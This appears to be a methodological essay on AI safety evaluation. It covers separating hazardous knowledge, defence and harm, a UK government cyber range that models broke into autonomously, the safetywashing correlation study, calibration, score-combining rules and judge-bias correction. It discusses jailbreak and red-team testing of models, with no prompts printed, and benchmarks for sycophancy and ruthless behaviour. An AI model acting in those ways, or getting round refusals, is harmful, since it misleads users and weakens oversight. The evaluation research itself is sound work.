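Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by reporting hazardous knowledge, defence and harm separately, as *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did for 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and defence with conversations in which an AI agent kept pressing the model to comply. For harm, it reported both how often the model didn't comply and how usable its content was when it did. Models with a strong defence produced content that was no less usable when they complied. Some of the apparent safety came from filters around the model that silently dropped exchanges, at rates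 of up to 78.6%. A harmless result may therefore reflect a refusal, an incompetent answer or a filter, and a single score can't distinguish them.

Judges from different model families agreed closely about defence but much less about harm. Three human experts agreed well on both (0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 is perfect), so the harm ratings aren't hopelessly subjective. The main judge ranked the cases in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But on a 100-point scale, its scores were 23.8 points too high for defence and 18.4 points too high for harm. It therefore made models look better defended than they were, and more dangerous than they were once their defence had failed. Jin and colleagues use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

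### One success rate with two meanings

A single number can properly be both a capability result and a risk result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes how three OpenAI models did on AISI's hardest range, a company network with stronger security than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, by Constantin's count in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

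These results measure skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a network, the same skill that makes the models dangerous if malicious people use them. AISI doesn't need a second test to infer the risk from the capability, and it considers the results to support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Any flaw in the range affects both the capability and the safety reading. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. If that made the task easier, the models look both more capable and more dangerous than they are. The range also had no security staff watching for intruders. Their absence matters little when measuring a model's capability to find a route through a hardened network, but it makes the same score a weaker measure of the risk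 that the model could rob a well-defended company.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rate doesn't depend on how willing they are to help. OpenAI measures willingness separately. In its tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, the newer model, is much better at attacking networks and much more likely to refuse. A combined harm score could have hidden this.

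### The safetywashing study

In the range, the risk score is plainly a capability score. It is harder to tell whether benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness or ethics also measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' scores on such benchmarks mainly follow their general capability. If they do, a developer can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress, the practice the title refers to.

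The study covered 27 base models, which have had no chat training, and 26 chat models. The researchers collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models, and took that sum as each model's capability score.

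One number can summarise 12 benchmarks reasonably well because models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. If every pair of b benchmarks correlated at r, the first component would account for

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

of the variance. The capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average among chat models, and with b = 12 the formula gives 70.2%. The actual figure was 70.8% (and 78.3% for base models), so the capability score is probably close to a plain average.

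Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
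| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an LLM judge rates highly | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.499 |
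| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks are closely tied to capability. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low, and point out that the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, correlate at 0.815. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with general capability about as strongly as those two maths sections correlate with each other. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the assumption that two measures capture different things because they have different names.

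Knowing what is right may be different from doing it. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, which more capable models do better. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure behaviour, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation with capability, because similar plausible arguments had often failed to predict their results.

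WMDP's correlation of −0.875 with general capability deserves more suspicion than it gets in *Safetywashing*. The paper describes the benchmark as a poor tool for safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores. That's true, but WMDP is a knowledge test with the scale reversed, so its scores depend on general capability about as strongly as those of ETHICS. A model that knows no biology would get an excellent safety score. The benchmark is more informative when a developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and wants to know how much is left, provided another test shows whether the model kept its ordinary knowledge.

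A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a low correlation. Partly random scores weaken a real correlation through the attenuation described earlier. If only a fifth of the variance in a benchmark's scores reflected real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.8 with capability would appear as 0.8 × √0.2, or 0.36, and the benchmark would count as having a low correlation.

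The correlations also depend on which models are tested. These ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, with capability scores from −7.56 to 4.85. Over such a wide range, almost anything that a very weak model does badly will correlate with capability. As a rough estimate from a standard formula for restricted samples, MT-Bench's correlation of 0.787 would fall to about 0.54 among models with half that spread in capability.

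All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on the same scale with models from 2025 and 2026. *FUSE* comes closest, with 12 commercial models. It found correlations of 0.326 to 0.557 between hazardous knowledge, defence and harm, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the three are distinct. However, with only 12 models, chance could plausibly explain any correlation below about 0.58, so the true values could be close to zero or as high as those for MT-Bench.

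### Calibration with and without accuracy

Calibration is the study's clearest example because simple arithmetic shows how capability affects the score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. This is useful for safety because people can then tell how far to trust an answer.

The Brier score, a common measure, is the average of (c − r)², where c is the model's confidence in the answer it chooses and r is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its right answers each contribute (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and its wrong ones (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is also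 perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.09.

For a model with constant confidence c and accuracy p, the Brier score splits into two terms:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, doesn't depend on c here, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A third model, which is right 90% of the time but always certain, shows how this can affect a comparison.

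| Accuracy | Confidence | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model has a far better Brier score than the weaker model whose confidence is exactly right. A developer who used Brier scores to compare the calibration of these models would wrongly choose the overconfident one.

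Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Across chat models, Brier scores on a broad knowledge test correlated with accuracy at 0.955 (counting a lower Brier score as better). For RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration term alone, the correlation was 0.201. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.152. They recommend RMS calibration error for both kinds of model, but accept that the Brier score can be suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy is less likely to differ.

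Removing the refinement term discards information that is useful for safety, a drawback they don't discuss. Suppose two models are both right 75% of the time. One always gives 75% confidence. The other gives 100% confidence for half its answers, all of which are right, and 50% for the rest, half of which are right. Both have zero calibration error, but only the second model's confidence scores help people decide which answers to check. The second model also has the better Brier score, 0.125 compared with 0.1875. Refinement therefore reflects both accuracy and the ability to flag doubtful answers, and an evaluator who removes it to isolate calibration should measure that ability separately.

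### Why two scores rise together

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can have several explanations. Both scores may come from the same instrument, whose errors affect both, as in the covariance formula from the polished-prose example. They may also share a cause, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Or greater capability may make models safer in some respects, since a model that answers medical questions more accurately is less likely to recommend a fatal dose.

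A shared judge can't by itself explain why MT-Bench scores correlate with capability. An LLM judge scores MT-Bench, but the 12 capability benchmarks have answer keys, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, also correlates with capability. The LLM judge's bias toward certain styles may still have raised or lowered the MT-Bench correlation. A more likely explanation is that people and LLM judges prefer correct, competent answers, so a test of their preferences partly measures competence.

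Test format is another possible explanation, and the 2026 comparison of 53 models by Desai and colleagues gives reason to take it seriously, but it can't account for everything here either. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. In the ambiguous ones, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. In the unambiguous ones, the text settles the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.373, and scores on the unambiguous questions at 0.768. If a shared format had produced the second correlation, it should have pushed the first upwards too. The unambiguous questions mainly test reading comprehension, yet Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have presented scores on them as a safety metric.

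Training compute is harder to separate from capability. Among chat models, MT-Bench scores correlated with compute at 0.798 and with capability at 0.787. Compute and capability correlated at 0.965 among base models. If that figure is similar for chat models, we can calculate partial correlations, which estimate how two variables relate when a third is held constant. The correlation between MT-Bench and capability falls to about 0.11 when compute is held constant, and the correlation between MT-Bench and compute falls to about 0.24 when capability is held constant. Since both correlations shrink so much, these data don't show which variable is responsible for the scores. Compute probably affects them largely through capability.

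A developer's work can also cause safety and capability to rise together. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. The company attributes this to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra is also far more capable. If OpenAI is right about the reason, safety and capability both improved because the company worked on both, and a chart of successive releases would show them rising together even if neither affected the other.

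Trends within model families give a partial check on whether a safety score mostly measures capability. In *FUSE*, hazardous knowledge rose in all four families over 41 months of releases, but defence changed differently across families and the usability of harmful content did not fall. If greater capability were enough to strengthen defence, defence should have improved in every family. Capability may still help in other areas, such as truthfulness, and the families also differed in their safety training.

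Stronger evidence comes from controlled experiments. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, but they couldn't test this on ordinary chatbots, where a bad answer might reflect reluctance. They therefore tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to have no safety restrictions, which was willing to answer in every case. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. StrongREJECT had graded those answers, so a quirk of the judge could have contributed. In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the same jailbreaks applied. Its accuracy fell in the same pattern, and this result could not have come from a judge's quirks because the answers were marked against an answer key.

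The same approach could test whether capability makes models safer. A developer would train versions of one model with different amounts of compute, give them all the same safety training, and measure their safety with a scorer and a format that the capability tests don't use. If the larger versions were safer, extra safety work couldn't explain the improvement. If the improvement disappeared when the developer changed the scorer, the original scorer would probably explain it. The developer would also need to report the refusal rate alongside a harm score like StrongREJECT, because the smallest version could score as the safest by giving useless answers.

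## Does a common scale make harm and performance comparable?

A developer who reports safety and helpfulness separately still has to choose between a safer model and a more useful one. Putting both scores on one scale seems to make the choice easy, but it invites three claims that are easy to run together:

- The two numbers have the same unit.
- Equal differences mean the same thing, so a one-point gain in safety is as large as a one-point gain in helpfulness.
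- A developer may give up some of one to get more of the other.

None of these guarantees the next. For accuracy and unfairness in bits, only the first clearly holds.

Whether the claims hold depends partly on the type of scale. An ordinal scale, such as medals, gives only an order. Gold ranks above silver, whatever the margin. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, but zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero.

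### Grades that share only a label

A 4 for helpfulness and a 4 for harmlessness may not be comparable. Even the steps within one scale can differ. On OpenAI's helpfulness rubric, a response moves from 1 to 2 by adding safety advice to a refusal, and from 3 to 4 by giving a full answer instead of a partial one. Yuan and colleagues report that their training method raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than a point, mainly by replacing flat refusals with cautions and safe alternatives. A one-point gain on harmless requests would reflect a different kind of improvement.

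If the steps between grades are unequal, averaging the grades can put the wrong model first. Suppose one model's two answers get 1 and 4, and another's get 2 and 2. The first model has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. But if grades 1 to 4 are really worth 0, 5, 6 and 7, the second model is better, averaging 5 against 3.5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that collecting more data can't fix this kind of error.

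The steps on a common scale seem least reliable where harm is most severe. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs answer ten questions about the hatefulness of online comments, then compared the resulting scale with one based on human answers. The two scales ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the LLM scale put much more distance between the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. On those three questions, the answer options didn't work as ordered steps, since a stronger answer didn't consistently require a more hateful comment. The LLMs still agreed well with each other about violence, so checking agreement between judges would not have exposed the problem.

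### What a reward point measures

Reward models have a different weakness. They are trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt would fit the preference data equally well. If the best answer to one question scores 3 and the best answer to another scores 1, the data doesn't imply that the first is better. Applying one cutoff to all prompts, as Pant did, relies on constants that the data doesn't determine.

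In practice, these per-prompt constants aren't arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to pick the top 30% of responses across 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale, so the constants had carried some information about quality.

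Developers can also collect labels that fix the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds, and proves that these labels determine a scale that preferences alone do not. Safe RLHF's safe-or-unsafe labels similarly set the zero point of its cost model. Neither method establishes how much helpfulness a point of harm is worth.

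### What an Elo point measures

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a score. A model that leads by d points should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) plots Anthropic's models by their Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The ratings came from crowdworkers who talked to two models at once and picked the better response at each turn.

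Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, and researchers put zero wherever it is convenient. In one chart, Bai and colleagues set it at a starting snapshot of a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) set it at the model Claude Instant 1.2, and *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) set it at a stock refusal in one analysis. A model rated zero on both scales is therefore not equally helpful and harmless in any absolute sense.

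The two ratings share a unit, the odds of winning a comparison. But those odds measure how often people prefer a model, not how much is at stake. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one gives out a recipe for a deadly poison in 1% of conversations and always loses those comparisons. That model wins 49.5% of the time overall, which puts it about 3.5 rating points behind. A model that wins 60% of the time because it is slightly more polite in every conversation leads by 70 points.

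Elo ratings also depend on what raters are told. Bai and colleagues asked their raters to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. They found a much smaller harmlessness gap than in their earlier work between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless. They attribute this to the instructions, though they had also switched to a different pool of raters. Late in training, the harmlessness rating of the model trained for both fell, probably because it was becoming more evasive. On a separate 0-to-4 scale of absolute harm, the same model was becoming less harmful.

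A model's rating also depends on the mix of prompts. If a model wins 70% of comparisons on coding and 40% on medicine, it wins 55% when the two are equally common but only 46% when four-fifths of the prompts are medical. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who released whichever model would get the highest Elo rating. The models came to specialise in the skill that was most common among the prompts. The rating depends on the mix of opponents too, since a model that does unusually well against one rival gains when that rival appears more often. A harmlessness rating from one study and a helpfulness rating from another therefore can't be compared just because both are in Elo points.

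### How the combining rule decides the ranking

Suppose model A scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.55 for safety, while model B scores 0.72 and 0.76.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.74 | A |
| Product | 0.523 | 0.547 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.55 | 0.72 | B |
| Most helpful with safety of at least 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.72 | A |
| Most helpful with safety of at least 0.6 | Excluded | 0.72 | B |

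The mean also requires comparable units, and the product requires a true zero. Doubling both safety scores, as if the unit were half as large, makes B the winner by the mean but doesn't change the ranking by the product. Adding 0.5 to both safety scores makes A the winner by the product (0.998 to 0.907) but doesn't change the ranking by the mean. Preference-based reward scores and Elo ratings have no true zero, so multiplying them makes no sense.

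A developer could avoid combining the scores by preferring one model to another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. That rule often gives no answer, and it can't choose between A and B. In *E2A-Bench* (2026), a test of how reliably models reason about financial charts, the rule could order only about 2% of the pairs among 20 models. The formula for combining scores also mattered a lot in that test, where one small model ranked 19th by the product of its four scores and 6th by their mean.

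The choice of averaging formula doesn't always affect rankings much. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests 26 models on long documents, found nearly identical rankings with three kinds of average. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 70.0 from the ordinary mean and 54.0 from the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores more. But if the same models tend to do well on every component, both formulas will rank them in much the same order. Safety and helpfulness scores often diverge, so the formula is likely to have more effect on rankings that combine them.

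### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards the product of a response's safety and helpfulness scores. Safety is 1 for a response that fully follows the company's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. A response can score high on helpfulness either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering useful alternatives. A chatbot that can't safely answer a request can therefore still earn a good reward.

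When safety and helpfulness are multiplied, greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety unless safety is 0. A borderline response with a safety of 0.7 and perfect helpfulness scores 0.7, more than a fully safe response with a helpfulness of 0.6. A refusal with no helpfulness scores 0, the same as dangerous instructions. This probably doesn't matter much, because the chatbot can almost always do better than a useless refusal by being indirectly helpful.

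The best evidence for the method comes from a controlled experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with safe completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, against 87% for the other. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other more helpful in 30%. They also favoured the safe-completion version when asked which response better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. This last comparison doesn't assume that a point of safety equals a point of helpfulness, because the reviewers weighed the two themselves.

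In the comparison of released models, GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less severe than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways. These results don't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because even the controlled experiment changed the whole training method.

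*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) used a similar product to test 20 models on 115 tasks. Each task had a benign version, a malicious version and a dual-use version that could serve either purpose. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56. A malicious request often leaves little room for safe help, so this score doesn't mean the model achieved 56% of what was possible. The product also hid a difference between strategies. When models answered dual-use requests only in general terms, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 19% when they first turned the request into a safer task.

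One LLM graded both factors in that study. On a sample of responses to dual-use requests, it rated harm 0.71 points lower than people did on a 0-to-3 scale, and helpfulness 0.44 points lower on a 1-to-4 scale. The two errors affect the product in opposite directions, so it could look about right even when both factors are wrong.

### Trade-offs or a safety threshold?

The argument for a common scale is that developers make trade-offs anyway. An annotator who gives one overall preference weighs safety against helpfulness privately, whereas a formula shows the weights, so others can dispute them. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a training method for models that also take images, instructs its grader to choose among five pairs of weights. Helpfulness gets all the weight when a query is completely harmless and none at the other extreme.

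Plotting the two scores together also shows how much helpfulness is lost with each gain in safety, and whether a new method reduces that loss. Such a plot let Bai and colleagues report that their new models were less harmful than earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. This comparison requires only a reliable ranking of the models on each axis, not an exchange rate between the two. It can also track progress over time if the raters, instructions and prompts stay the same.

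One objection is that a weighted average lets performance offset danger. Even if safety has 60% of the weight, a model with perfect helpfulness and zero safety scores 0.4 and beats a model that scores 0.3 on both. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any positive weights, and concludes that a combined score should rank only systems that have already met the safety requirement. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, gives the example of a robot that navigates superbly but detects falls poorly. Such a robot should not qualify to move patients, however well it navigates.

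Some developers set safety requirements that a model's usefulness doesn't lower. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risks. People still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

A model can meet a limit on average harm even when many of its responses are unsafe. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet Safe RLHF's harm limit but settled for the average, because they could not guarantee safety for every possible response. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which passes, even though the second response is unsafe. The paper proposes counting every safe response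 as 0, which raises the average to +2.5, so training continues to penalise the unsafe response. Peng, Guo and colleagues tried both approaches on a model that already met the average limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training on the average made it no safer, while training on the corrected cost reduced the number of unsafe responses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the average across responses meets the limit. This protects against a lucky sample, but very safe responses can still offset dangerous ones.

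Averages also hide severity. An average safety score of 0.99 could come from 100 responses with trivial faults or from 99 perfect responses and one catastrophe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, therefore recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of violations as well as averages. Evaluators also need very large samples to measure rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 responses, an evaluator needs about 30,000 responses with no failures.

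To apply a threshold, a judge must score responses at the right level as well as rank them in the right order. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 LLM judge set-ups with people who had experience in the relevant jobs. The workers rated 61.1% of AI responses to workplace tasks as acceptable, meaning at least 7 out of 9. Most of the judges ranked responses moderately well, but their estimates of the acceptable share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. The study measured quality of work, not safety, but a safety judge with the same fault could pass almost everything or almost nothing.

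Setting a safety threshold still involves a trade-off between harm and performance. A model that refuses every request would pass most safety thresholds, so developers need a measure of usefulness to choose among the models that pass. A developer who allows one dangerous answer in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 accepts more harm in exchange for a more useful model. Developers set the threshold before anyone sees how well a particular model performs, which makes it harder to relax the limit for an impressive one.

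## How can shared error be detected and corrected?

An evaluator can detect shared error by comparing a judge's grades with a second measure of the same constructs or with a set of gold labels. Under some assumptions, the evaluator can then remove the error.

### Two constructs, two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In a small version for chatbots, an LLM judge and human raters would each score the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

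The matrix below uses the numbers from the example of the judge that favours polished prose, with helpfulness as the capability. True helpfulness and true harmlessness correlate at −0.30. Polish doesn't affect the human raters' scores, and the only error in those scores is random, with a variance of 0.25.

| | Judge, helpfulness | Judge, harmlessness | Humans, helpfulness | Humans, harmlessness |
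|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, helpfulness | (0.86) | | | |
| Judge, harmlessness | 0.11 | (0.86) | | |
| Humans, helpfulness | 0.68 | −0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Humans, harmlessness | −0.20 | 0.68 | −0.24 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two rounds of scoring by the same method. The judge is more reliable than the humans even though its scores are less accurate, because it favours the same polished responses every time.

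The two entries of 0.68 show that the scores track their constructs, since the judge and the humans largely agree on which responses are helpful and which are harmless. Campbell and Fiske also want this agreement to be stronger than any correlation between different constructs, whether one method or two produced the scores. It is, since 0.68 is well above both 0.11 and −0.20. Finally, they want the constructs to show the same pattern of relationships whichever method does the scoring. The judge fails this test because helpfulness and harmlessness correlate positively when it grades both, and negatively in every other combination.

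The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is 0.11 when the judge grades both and −0.20 when it grades only one. This gap of about 0.3 shows the halo. Campbell and Fiske attribute such a gap to the shared method, provided the reliabilities are similar. Its size is close to the 29% of the variance in the judge's grades that comes from polish. An evaluator who saw only the 0.11 would probably conclude that the judge distinguishes the two criteria.

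The matrix can also correct the correlation. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the humans' errors, dividing −0.20 by 0.68 gives −0.30, the true value. (When the paired entries differ, the evaluator uses their geometric means.)

That assumption may well be wrong, because LLMs learn from human preferences. Suppose the human raters like polish half as much as the judge does. Their agreement with the judge rises from 0.68 to 0.81, which makes the judge look better, while the −0.20 shrinks to −0.03. The same division now gives −0.04, so the real conflict almost disappears from the result. Campbell and Fiske accept that independence is a matter of degree, and that in practice evaluators can perhaps hope only for evidence of relative validity.

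They also complained that most researchers published only part of a matrix, measuring either one trait in two ways or several traits in one way. Much of the evidence on LLM judges has the same gaps. Feuer and colleagues, for example, correlated five criteria without human scores for them. Fuller tables often reflected badly on the measures. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

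Researchers have recently begun to use the matrix on AI systems. *EviDial* (2026), which examines whether correct predictions of depression rest on evidence, reports an average correlation of 0.74 for the same trait measured by different methods, and 0.31 for different traits measured by the same method. These averages were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese data and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English data, although the two datasets also differed in sources and instruments.

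*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a matrix to compare two personality questionnaires that the models filled in. It then checked the models' self-reports mainly against human ratings of their behaviour, because LLM judges might share biases with the models they rate.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the matrix as a general framework for LLM evaluation and would screen judges by how often irrelevant edits change their verdicts. This screen isn't enough, because a judge that gave every response the same grade would pass. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested on scientific claims would also do well, yet they largely failed to detect when an edit made a claim more certain. None of these three papers fills in the matrix for helpfulness and harmlessness.

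### Correcting a rate with gold labels

When a score is a simple rate, such as the share of requests a model refuses, an evaluator can correct it directly. The formula given earlier for a detector's measured rate, solved for the true rate, becomes

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

In the refusal example, the detector wrongly classified 20% of one model's answers as refusals and missed no real refusals. It measured refusal rates of 84% on harmful requests and 28% on benign ones. The formula recovers the true rates of (0.84 − 0.2)/0.8, or 80%, on harmful requests and (0.28 − 0.2)/0.8, or 10%, on benign ones.

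The evaluator has to estimate the error rates separately for each model. The detector made no mistakes on the model that answers plainly, so that model's observed refusal rate of 10% on benign requests was already correct. Adjusting it with the other model's error rate would give −12.5%, which is impossible. Using the average false-positive rate of 10% for both models would give corrected refusal rates of 0% and 20% on benign requests, widening the false gap between them from 18 points to 20. With the right error rate for each model, both corrected rates are 10%.

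Each criterion also needs its own error rates. A judge may be good at spotting dangerous instructions and poor at recognising useful advice, so gold labels for harmlessness can't correct its helpfulness scores. The refusal detector is an exception because it mistakes the same share of answers for refusals in both tests.

Even then, the common correction of subtracting the judge's average error on labelled cases can fail. On harmful requests that error is 4 points, and subtracting 4 from the 28% on benign requests leaves 24%, still far too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula above, which dates from 1978 work on medical screening, remains unbiased when the mix of cases changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. If those rates depend on something like response length, Lee and colleagues suggest in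 a poster on this work correcting each group of responses separately and then averaging the results.

The formula corrects a rate but doesn't change the individual verdicts. It can correct a published score, but a developer can't use it to identify which responses received the wrong reward during training.

### What the correction costs

Correction makes a score less precise. The evaluator knows the error rates only from a limited number of gold labels, and dividing by a number below 1 magnifies any mistake. Suppose an evaluator runs the refusal detector on 1,000 benign requests and has people check the responses to another 100 chosen at random. For the model that adds caveats, the typical results are:

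| Estimate of refusals on benign requests | Typical result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 28% | ±3 points |
| Detector, corrected with the 100 human labels | 10% | ±10 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 10% | ±6 points |
| Human labels and detector, weighted optimally | 10% | ±5 points |

The uncorrected score is precise but wrong. Correcting it makes it right on average, but the evaluator would have done better to use the human labels without the detector.

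Lee and colleagues, who presented their work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. Suppose the judge is right with probability q on both correct and incorrect responses, and can grade an unlimited number of them. If the true rate is θ and the set of gold labels is large, the corrected judge is more precise when

θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

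The left side of the inequality is largest when the true rate θ is 50%, and even then the judge must be right more than 85.4% of the time for the inequality to hold. If the judge is right 90% of the time, it holds only when θ is between about 17% and 83%.

This is a problem for safety testing, where failures are often rare. If 2% of a model's responses are unsafe, the judge must be right more than 98% of the time before the corrected score is more accurate than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone.

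None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The method treats human verdicts as correct, but Chatbot Arena users can reasonably prefer different answers, so some of the judges' "errors" there may be differences in taste.

The correction removed most of the bias in practice. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the 95% intervals for six models contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate similar models. Evaluators can narrow them somewhat by collecting more labels for the kind of response the judge gets wrong more often.

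### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

An evaluator can combine the judge with the human labels, as in the last row of the table, giving the judge only as much weight as its agreement with the labels justifies. With the best weight, the combination is at least as precise as the labels alone, but the gain is limited.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated that limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels on one model's responses. However many extra responses the judge grades, no unbiased method that relies on its yes-or-no verdicts can make n gold labels worth more than

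n / (1 − ρ²).

In the refusal example, ρ² is 0.29, so 100 labels are worth at most 140.

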